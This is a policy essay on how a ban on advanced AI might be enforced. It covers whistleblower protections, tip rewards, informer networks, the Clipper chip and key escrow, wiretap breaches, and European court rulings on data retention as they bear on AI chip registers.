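Vague boundaries endanger researchers because investigators can misunderstand technical work. In 2015 the FBI arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, accusing him of sending China the design of a restricted device. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after experts explained that the drawings showed something else. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, prosecuted several university scientists over undisclosed ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and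 colleagues, reported a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. About 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but far more researchers were afraid than had been charged.

### How many people this would involve

Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates, which depend on whose skills count as dangerous.

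| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The drafters reached the rough figure of 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 contributors listed for six companies' models and allowing for companies that do not publish such lists. For the hardware industry, they suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring their million employees.

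Interviewing a few hundred people a year would be manageable for a government, and most of them would already expect some scrutiny. But a small group with a new approach to AI might not include anyone from the leading companies. To cover that possibility, officials would have to look at the 70,000 conference attendees, including students presenting their first paper, and they would still miss a talented outsider.

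### Employees who report their employers

A government could wait for people to come forward instead of tracking researchers. Public debate often fails to distinguish between three kinds of informant. An employee may choose to report something seen at work. A paid tipster has a financial reason to report and may be anybody, including a rival or a former spouse. An informer in a standing network reports regularly to an official, who chooses the targets. Protecting employees poses the least danger to everybody else, because it mostly stops companies from punishing people for reporting what they already know.

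Whistleblowers in the AI industry have had little protection. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve legal conduct. A ban would close part of this gap, because a prohibited training run would be a crime that an employee could report.

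California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report safety risks even when their company has broken no law. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other whistleblower groups praised it for this. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risk must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A data-center technician who noticed undeclared chips would probably not qualify.

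The European Union's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission said that, starting August 2, 2026, people who used it would be legally protected from retaliation.

Congress has considered a broader rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups supported the bill in a letter. It was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defense bill that may also carry the Chip Security Act. Cooper and Burke (2026)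 note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill.

The draft agreement would go further than any of these laws. It would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, and relatives who might suffer for a disclosure. It would also void nondisclosure agreements that blocked such disclosures, and governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families.

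Asylum matters because the most valuable whistleblower might be a Chinese or American engineer on a secret government project. The draft would require the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it would also require the body to share everything with Washington and Beijing, with no exception for those identities. These duties conflict, and if the second prevailed, the body would have to give Beijing an engineer's report of a secret Chinese project, along with the engineer's identity. The draft allows anonymous reports, but in a small team the details alone might identify the source.

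### Paying for tips

The main American model for paying informants is the reward program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The program has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*.

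The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government. If the Justice Department takes over the case and wins, that person usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If the department declines the case and the person wins without it, the share is 25 to 30 percent. People filed 979 such suits in the year ending September 2024.

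Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds want to apply the idea to AI chips. Their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for information about export violations, including smuggling. A House committee approved a companion bill in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the Warner-Rounds bill unanimously in May, according to a release from Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

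Under the bill, rewards would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, and foreigners could claim them. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for unlicensed sales to the Chinese company Huawei. A tip that led to a fine of that size could earn $30 million to $90 million. Supporters argue that regulators are missing violations that insiders could report. According to Lawfare, the chipmaker TSMC reported a violation involving Huawei only after an outside research firm had examined a Huawei chip, and by then millions of chips had gone to China.

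There is fairly good evidence that rewards help expose fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The False Claims Act offers large rewards in health care because the government is a major customer there. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the difference. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later compared companies whose employees had just become eligible for rewards under the SEC program with companies already subject to similar state laws. They estimated that the program made accounting fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely. But British financial regulators reviewed the American programs in 2014 and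 found no evidence that rewards improved the number or quality of reports.

Bad tips seem to be a nuisance in these programs but not a serious problem. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that larger rewards led to more frivolous suits. But someone filing a False Claims Act suit usually needs a lawyer willing to work for a share of the winnings, and the lawyer will turn away weak cases, whereas a tip line has no such filter. A false fraud tip usually costs a company legal fees, while a false report of banned AI research could bring inspectors to someone's home.

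A ban would also make it harder to fund rewards from fines. A foreign government or a criminal gang with a hidden cluster is unlikely to pay fines, so officials would have to offer fixed rewards. Scher and colleagues add that paying for information about a rival power's secret project might look like paying its citizens to betray it.

### Standing networks of informers

Tips are voluntary, so a government that received too few might start recruiting informers. The draft agreement's appendix on locating chips suggests that domestic authorities could infiltrate smuggling rings and pose as buyers or sellers, and that leaders could promote reporting of hidden chips as a "patriotic or humanitarian duty." The agreement does not propose a secret network of informers inside laboratories.

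The United States tried something like this during the First World War. The American Protective League, a volunteer group working with the Justice Department, enlisted about 250,000 people to report on suspected disloyalty. Its targets included union organizers, opponents of the war and German immigrants.

The best evidence on the lasting effects comes from East Germany. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had around 189,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16 million. They reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives, usually to an officer who met them regularly. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the consequences in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021).

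The economists compared counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more aggressively than others, so neighboring counties that were otherwise similar could have quite different numbers of informers. Comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones across the whole country could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual. The average was about four informers for every 1,000 residents, and the range was about one to ten. The economists matched these figures with a long-running household survey that followed the same people after German reunification in 1990.

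People from counties with more informers were less likely to trust strangers and public institutions more than a decade after the Stasi ceased to exist. They also earned less, had higher unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves. The method assumes that neighboring districts did not differ in other ways that affected these outcomes, which the economists tested as far as the data allowed. The method also cannot fully separate the harm done by the spying from the harm done when people later read their files and learned who had informed on them.

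AI research is a small field, so a democracy enforcing a ban would need few informers to watch it as closely as the Stasi watched East Germany, which had about one informer for every 87 people. At that rate, there would be fewer than 60 informers among the 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies. A democracy would not have the Stasi's power to ruin people's careers and imprison them for their opinions. But researchers depend on sharing half-finished ideas with colleagues, and they would probably share less if they worried that a colleague might be an informer.

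### Whether tips spare everyone else

Supporters can argue that tips protect privacy. A good tip points to one building, so officials don't need to search others. It can also provide the specific suspicion that a judge wants before issuing a warrant. An employee's report can expose the people running a hidden cluster without continuous monitoring of every hospital and university above the threshold.

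This works best for large projects, because more people know about them. Suppose each person with knowledge of a secret project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^n, where n is the number of people who know

With 100 people, the chance is 87 percent in the first year. With five people, it is under 10 percent in the first year and only 40 percent after five years. These figures are probably too high for a government project, since a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten the rest.

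Tips are therefore weakest for small teams, which are also the hardest to find by monitoring hardware. They could replace some inspections of large sites, but they would not reliably find the small teams that were the reason for watching researchers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking on other countries but only somewhat useful at home, where governments have better options such as mandatory reporting and sales records. Their proposal uses tips in addition to technical monitoring. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a lack of tips from the other side's employees as proof that no banned work is happening.

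### Keeping a tip line from becoming a weapon

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act already contains some useful protections. Under the Senate text, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), tipsters can be paid only for information they have sworn to under penalty of perjury. Officials may bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, and anyone who knowingly lies loses protection from retaliation. A frightened employee can report anonymously, but people who want a reward take some legal risk and may have to identify themselves.

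Other parts of the text would be risky in a ban. It generally denies rewards for information obtained through a crime, but the exceptions also apply to that rule, so a person who broke into a company's computers could still be paid for a report that seemed necessary to stop "significant financial harm." Officials could share a tipster's identity with foreign police. BIS could spend any fine money left after rewards and running costs on its own enforcement, which would give it a financial interest in finding violations.

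The House bill pays only when the fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, while the Senate version has no minimum. The House rule is better for civil liberties because nobody could profit from reporting a student with a few graphics cards. A ban should keep a high minimum and pay only for tips about hardware and prohibited training runs. If it also paid for tips about research, people could earn money by reporting their colleagues' private conversations.

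Officials should also have to find some evidence of their own before acting on an anonymous report. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that police could not frisk a young man at a bus stop based only on an anonymous call saying he had a gun. Under the same principle, officials running a tip line would not count a foreign name, a trip to China or an unpopular opinion as evidence. They would ask tipsters whether they compete with the company they are accusing, since a rival's information may be accurate but deserves a closer check.

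Neither the bill nor the draft agreement sets a deadline for officials to delete a tip that turns out to be false. Without one, an unproven accusation might still be on file when its subject applied for a visa or a research grant. An independent reviewer could enforce deletion and publish how many tips could not be substantiated and whether they disproportionately concerned people of one nationality. Immigration officers should not be able to search the records, because foreign researchers who feared deportation would be less likely to report what they knew.

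## The Clipper chip and key escrow

Surveillance built into hardware, unlike a tip line, doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. The best-known attempt at it is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. The government kept a copy of every chip's key so that it could decrypt calls when it had legal authority to listen, an arrangement engineers call key escrow. Critics of AI chip tracking cite Clipper as a warning, because hardly anyone outside the government bought it and officials gave up on the idea within the decade. Only some of the reasons for its failure apply to AI chips.

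### Why the government wanted it

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls too well for anyone to wiretap. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it. The NSA hurriedly designed a substitute chip that gave the authorities access. AT&T recalled the original device and adopted the NSA's chip, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each.

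The White House (1993) promised that the Clipper chip would protect private calls and company secrets while still letting police intercept criminals' calls. Companies were free to ignore the chip, but the government could put pressure on them through export controls. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. The government refused to license encryption it could not break, but it would let companies export Clipper products to most foreign customers.

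### How the chip worked

In 1994 the program's manager, Miles Smid, and one of its outside reviewers, Dorothy Denning, published a detailed description of the system. As Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain, it worked like this:

1. In a secure facility, a computer gave each chip a serial number, a secret key unique to that chip, and a "family key" that all the chips shared.
2. The computer split the unique key into two parts. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to an office in the Treasury.
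3. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key for that call only. The chips used it to scramble the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
4. Each chip also sent a "law enforcement access field." This contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's unique key, along with the serial number and a code for checking that the field was valid. The family key encrypted the whole field.
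5. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid field.
6. Police with a wiretap order intercepted the call, opened the field with the family key and read the serial number.
7. They sent the number to both agencies with proof of their legal authority. A special machine combined the two parts of the unique key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

The split used a simple operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of digits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Suppose a chip's key was 1011. The computer might give one agency the random string 0110 and the other 1101:

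0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011

Either string alone reveals nothing about the key. Real keys had 80 binary digits, but were split in the same way, so a corrupt official at one agency would have learned nothing useful. However, both agencies belonged to the executive branch, and no court held part of a key.

Other safeguards separated the staff who programmed the chips from those who stored the keys and those who used them. Nobody had to see a key, and police had to erase it when their authority to listen ended. But a chip's unique key could decrypt every call the chip ever encrypted, including calls recorded before the wiretap order, so the time limit depended on officials following the rules.

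The NSA kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a product that used the cipher without the access field. Its 80-bit key allows about 17 million times as many possibilities as the 56-bit key of the public standard of the time, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the cipher for hidden weaknesses. The government invited a few cryptographers, including Denning, to examine it, and they found no significant risk of a hidden way in. Everyone else had to trust them until the NSA published the design in 1998.

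### Why it failed

In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994, 80 percent opposed the Clipper plan. American technology companies warned that foreign customers would not buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and those customers could already choose from hundreds of encryption products made in other countries. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, and the government was the main buyer of that product.

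In 1994 Blaze experimented with a related device that the NSA had given him, and found that the chip could not reliably enforce its access field. A determined user could use the strong encryption while preventing the authorities from recovering the session key. The flaw did not help anyone else listen in, but it undermined the reason for building the chip. *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

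NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied for the government that its researchers had known a user could defeat the access feature with "substantial time and trouble," and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely buy a different device. Denning and Smid added that the method was too slow for live phone calls and that later devices would resist it. These were reasonable answers about the flaw, but the government had conceded a larger problem. If a careful criminal could buy another device, the government would mostly gain access to the calls of people who had no reason to hide.

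Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better access field. The growing store of keys would have attracted thieves. The chip also made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. By the end of the 1990s the government had relaxed its export rules and dropped key escrow.

Police managed without key escrow for some time. In 2010, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. Encryption became a much bigger obstacle once phones and messaging apps began applying it automatically, so the 2010 figures do not show that police could do without escrowed keys today.

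### The cryptographers' reports

After Clipper, officials promoted "key recovery," in which companies or other third parties would hold the keys. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Blaze and eight other experts, argued that every such design is risky because fast, secret access for the authorities requires a second route to the message, outside the user's control. Insiders can abuse that route, and thieves can look for it. Key recovery also conflicts with deleting each session key immediately after use, a practice that stops someone who breaks in later from reading old messages.

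Their other main argument was that a national system would have to serve thousands of police agencies and products and millions of users, and that nobody knew how to build anything so complex securely. They said key recovery would make everyone's communications more expensive and less secure, but did not say it was impossible.

Most of the same experts wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) after leaders in the United States and Britain called for access to encrypted messages. They thought such access would do more damage than it would have in 1997 because much more now depended on the internet. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that unlocked messages for American police would find it hard to refuse China. One of their examples was from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders used wiretap functions built into Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones,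 including the prime minister's.

In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disputed the objection that criminals would simply switch to another service to avoid such access, though the officials expected the details of any access scheme to become public. Convenience probably does keep many ordinary criminals on popular apps, but a government or company that plans to hide thousands of AI chips is more likely to switch.

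### Attacks on wiretap systems

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems that handled such orders. The next month, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics (FBI and CISA 2024). The hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

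That could have told China whom American investigators were watching. But Fortune (2024) reported that officials believed the hackers wanted more than wiretap data, and the hackers may not have got in through the wiretap systems. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that they breached at least nine companies. A 2022 report for the cybersecurity agency had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" across American phone networks, and the agency withheld it from the public for four years. The hack is therefore better evidence that spies will take surveillance records they can reach than it is that wiretap access caused the breach.

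Police agencies' own systems can be vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The FBI said in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine that the intruder had gained access through a third party. The draft agreement's technical body would hold comparable records about every monitored data center, and many contractors would probably need to connect to its systems.

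### Britain's demand to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can open them for the police. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep most of the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read the files those keys protect, even in response to a lawful request. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users in February 2025 after receiving a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

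The American government objected, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order, which covers only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

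For almost two years, British officials would not say whether a notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple one, and rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). As of November 21, new users in Britain still could not turn on the feature, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

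Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

The British government compares its power to a judge's power to authorize a search of a criminal's home or car, and says it never gets direct access to a company's systems. But a warrant to search one house doesn't weaken the neighbors' locks, whereas this notice appears to have removed the option of stronger encryption for everyone in Britain, including people whom no investigator suspects.

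### How well the comparison with AI chips holds

Clipper required the government to hold secret keys because police wanted to hear what callers said. The location checks that CSET favors need no escrow, because the server that checks a chip's signed replies holds only public keys. Hackers who stole these keys could not use them to impersonate a chip or read anything on it. The 1997 warning about stores of secret keys does not apply to these checks, as long as the manufacturer keeps no copies of the chips' secret keys.

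Other keys would still be worth stealing, including the master key that a manufacturer typically uses to vouch for its chips and the keys to any remote licensing or shutdown system.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Clipper's family key alone | See which chips took part in an intercepted call |
| Clipper's family key and every unique key | Decrypt recorded calls from all the chips |
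| One AI chip's secret key | Answer location checks for that chip from another computer |
| A chip manufacturer's master key | Pass off fake chips as genuine ones |
| Keys to a remote shutdown system | Stop large numbers of chips at once |

Theft of the AI chips' signing keys would mainly harm the enforcers, who could no longer trust the chips' replies or other attestations. A theft of Clipper's escrowed keys would have harmed callers' privacy instead. The comparison is much closer, though, when inspectors can read an operator's code and data.

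Clipper was also voluntary for private buyers, and people defeated it mainly by not buying it. Chip owners would have no such choice under a ban. Those who objected would have to persuade a court or a legislature, which takes longer than buying a different product. They also couldn't replace their hardware with free software, since no program can substitute for 10,000 H100s. Clipper's commercial failure is therefore weak evidence that AI chip tracking would fail, at least while advanced chips are scarce.

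A register of data-center chips would also be smaller than the Clipper system. It might cover a few thousand owners, few enough for officials to know each one, while Clipper's designers wanted it in ordinary telephones. The register would therefore be simpler than the system that worried Abelson and his co-authors. But a hospital or cloud company holds information about many other people, so a leak would affect more people than the number of owners suggests. If the rules were extended to gaming cards, the register would have to cover millions of owners, as Clipper would have.

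Foreign distrust of the Clipper chip is a more direct precedent for AI chips. The H20 dispute showed that talk of tracking can alarm a buyer even if nobody has found a backdoor. Most buyers cannot yet get equally good chips in large numbers from another country, but American tracking rules would give them a reason to switch as soon as they could. A ban covering every manufacturer would remove that option, though each government would then have to trust checks on chips made by its rival.

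Clipper's split keys could help with that. The authorities could encrypt sensitive inspection records and give one part of the key to Washington and the other to Beijing, so that neither government could open a company's records alone. This would protect the records better than dividing a key between two departments that answer to the same president. The draft agreement would have to be changed, because as written it would send both governments everything the inspectors learned.

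Blaze's finding is the most useful lesson for an enforcer because a Clipper phone had to enforce a rule against its own user, as an AI chip that reports its location must against its owner. NIST could dismiss an attack that took "substantial time and trouble" because few callers would bother, but a company hiding a billion-dollar cluster would make the effort, perhaps by extracting its chips' keys, as Tee and Happel warned. Blaze found the problem about a year after the government announced Clipper. Governments could let independent researchers attack AI chip trackers for at least that long before relying on them, and publish the designs so more people could look for flaws.

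Apple's experience in Britain suggests that even if engineers built a tracker that collected very little, a government with a power like Britain's could secretly order the manufacturer to collect more, and the chip's owner might never find out.

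## European court rulings on bulk data retention

Two European courts have been ruling for more than a decade on how much data governments may collect about people who are not under suspicion. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets EU law for the 27 member states. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain.

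Neither court appears to have ruled on monitoring AI chips, and most of their cases concern phone and internet records. But they regularly consider, as American courts often do not, whether a government was entitled to have a record created or kept at all, even if no official ever reads it. A ban on advanced AI would create many such records.

### The proportionality test

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has been binding since 2009. Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, and requires a legal basis, a specified purpose and an independent supervisor for their use. Article 52(1) lets governments limit these rights if the limit passes a test, which courts apply roughly as follows:

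1. A clear law provides for the limit.
2. The limit leaves the essence of the right intact.
3. It serves a genuine public interest or protects other people's rights.
4. It is suitable, meaning that it can actually help achieve that aim.
5. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well.
6. The harm it does is not excessive for the importance of the aim.

Preventing human extinction would easily satisfy step 3, but most of the surveillance laws that the CJEU has rejected failed at step 5. Under step 2, no aim, however important, can justify destroying the essence of a right. In *Schrems* (2015), the CJEU held that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications destroys the essence of the right to privacy.

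### From a total prohibition to exceptions

The first major case, *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), concerned an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years, so that police could investigate serious crime. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. 5RB's *Court rules Directive to be a serious and disproportionate interference* explains that the retained data revealed how often a person contacted particular people, and from where.

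The CJEU annulled the directive. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a 2025 briefing for the European Parliament by Mildebrath and González Vidal, describes the court's objections. The directive covered people with no connection to crime, including those whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It also set no proper limits on police access, did not vary the retention period by how useful the data were, and did not require companies to keep the data in the EU.

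Several countries kept similar national laws. The day after the 2014 judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing the data, and the regulator later ordered it to resume. Tom Watson, a British member of parliament, challenged Britain's law. In *Tele2 and Watson* (2016), the CJEU held that EU law forbids general retention for fighting crime, because such retention makes the exception to the confidentiality of communications the rule. Governments could still order targeted retention to fight serious crime, if they limited the data, the people and the period to what was strictly necessary.

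In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France and Belgium defended general retention partly on national security grounds. The CJEU allowed governments to order it, as an exception, when their country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable." A court or independent body must be able to review and overrule the order. The order must also have a time limit, which the government may extend if the threat persists. The Court reasoned that national security matters more than fighting even serious crime and can therefore justify a more serious intrusion.

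A milder German law required companies to store connection data for ten weeks and location data for four, according to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the CJEU rejected this too, because a few weeks of such data can still reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. The law's strict rules on access did not make it lawful, because the Court treats storing data and accessing it as separate intrusions that each need their own justification, according to the law firm Wiggin. An enforcer of an AI ban therefore could not justify bulk retention by promising to access very little of the data.

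The CJEU relaxed its approach in April 2024, in a second case called *La Quadrature du Net*. A French anti-piracy agency was matching internet addresses to names to warn people suspected of illegally sharing music and films. The full court, which sits only in exceptional cases, held that governments may require companies to keep everyone's internet addresses, even to fight ordinary crime, if the companies maintain a "genuinely watertight separation" between those addresses and other data. The Court reasoned that the addresses reveal little about a person's private life if nobody can combine them with other records. Officials would need independent approval once repeated requests about the same person could reveal more.

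Under these rulings, the more revealing the data, the more important the purpose must be. The table is based on Mildebrath and González Vidal's summary.

| What companies must keep or do | Purpose that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Keep basic identity details of all customers | Fighting any crime |
| Keep the internet addresses from which all customers connect | Fighting serious crime, or any crime if the addresses are strictly separated from other data |
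| Keep traffic and location data for selected people, places or periods | Fighting serious crime or preventing serious threats to public security |
| Keep traffic and location data for everyone | Countering a serious, genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security |
| Analyze everyone's traffic and location data automatically | The same kind of threat, with a person checking every match |

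Before officials look at traffic or location data, a court or independent administrative body must approve the request, except in an emergency. A public prosecutor does not count as independent. If companies kept data on everyone for national-security reasons, police also cannot use it to investigate crime, even serious crime.

### The rules could change again

The European Commission has been considering a new data retention law. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Commission had not published the impact assessment it had planned to finish in the first quarter, and that at least one influential government had reservations. Most governments support keeping data for around a year. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists hosting companies and cloud storage among the services that might have to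 keep records, so the plans could also affect people who rent computing power.

A pending Belgian case could change the rules sooner. On September 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general whose opinions advise the CJEU but do not bind it, proposed rejecting Belgium's law on storing data to detect fraud and network attacks. But he suggested extending the 2024 ruling to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Companies could then keep records on everyone if technical barriers prevented anyone from combining them.

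Digital-rights campaigners object that this would reverse protections dating from 2014. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) agree in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that the present rules are complicated, but they blame the exceptions the Court has already made. If the judges follow Szpunar, usage logs covering all cloud customers would become much easier to defend.

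Evidence that retention works is thin, though governments have long argued for it. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes a study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, which found that crime began to fall at least a year after retention started. The cause seemed to be deterrence rather than more arrests. If so, retention reduced crime by making people feel watched, which is also how surveillance discourages lawful behavior.

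### Interception and encryption

The Strasbourg court has been more willing to accept bulk surveillance. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) arose from Edward Snowden's disclosure that British intelligence was collecting communications in bulk from internet cables. The court held that a country may do this if it has safeguards at every stage. Britain's system failed because a minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications did not list the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

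The judges also treated bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive at each stage, from the first collection of data to an analyst reading someone's messages. If inspectors applied the same reasoning in a data center, a device that hashes network traffic would need less justification than a person who opens the files.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights set a firmer limit. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all messages for up to six months and records about them for a year, and to help the security agency decrypt messages. When the agency demanded access to the messages of six suspects, Telegram said it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. The court found that Russia had violated the right to private life and that general access to message content, without sufficient safeguards, damaged the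 very essence of that right. Apple can make a similar argument in Britain, which is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

### A register of data-center chips

Both courts would probably uphold a confidential register of large AI clusters, because it would mainly describe machines and the companies that own them, and companies have weaker privacy claims than people do. In *Schecke* (2010), the CJEU held that a company can rely on Articles 7 and 8 over published information about it only if its official name identifies a person. Companies also have rights to property, to run a business and to some protection for their premises, but governments can usually limit these rights if they have a good reason to regulate.

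The draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s would also help the register in court. Making a phone call does not connect a person to terrorism, which is why courts keep rejecting general retention of phone data. The owner of a large cluster has equipment that is relevant to the ban, even if they are doing nothing wrong. Judges could therefore see the register as a targeted measure based on an objective criterion.

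Publishing the chip register would make it easier for outsiders to check the inspectors' work, but publishing the names of the people who own the companies in it might be illegal. In 2022 the CJEU struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to information about companies' beneficial owners, though authorities could still use that information.

A register of gaming cards would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because regular pings to people's homes would begin to resemble the location data in *SpaceNet*. The strict necessity test would also weigh against keeping detailed ping timings if officials needed only a yes-or-no answer. If engineers invented a less intrusive check that worked as well, governments would find it hard to justify a more revealing one legally.

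### Identity records of all cloud customers

Keeping every cloud customer's name and address would probably be legal as well. The CJEU allows general retention of basic identity details without requiring a time limit. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the Strasbourg court upheld a rule that phone companies must record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. The court reasoned that these details revealed little by themselves and that the law limited how officials could use them. The same reasoning could apply to server rentals, although activists who need anonymity would lose it.

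The American proposal of 2024 would have made providers keep foreign customers' connection logs for at least two years. A European rule that did the same for every customer would be hard to defend. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* reports that the 2020 judgment also stops governments from requiring hosting companies to retain personal data generally and indiscriminately. An analysis published by JD Supra concludes that the same principles apply to cloud providers.

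A government could instead require logs only from customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. It could also use a "quick freeze," in which officials order a provider to preserve the records it already keeps on a suspected customer for billing or security. Spain and Poland allow such orders for 90 days. European Commission figures from 2011 suggested that about 90 percent of the data police requested were no more than six months old, so a blanket two-year rule would look excessive.

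Those figures come from ordinary crime, though. An illegal training run might be discovered only when someone used the finished model, perhaps years later. A government could argue for keeping records of very large chip rentals for longer, but that argument would not apply to someone who rented one chip for an afternoon.

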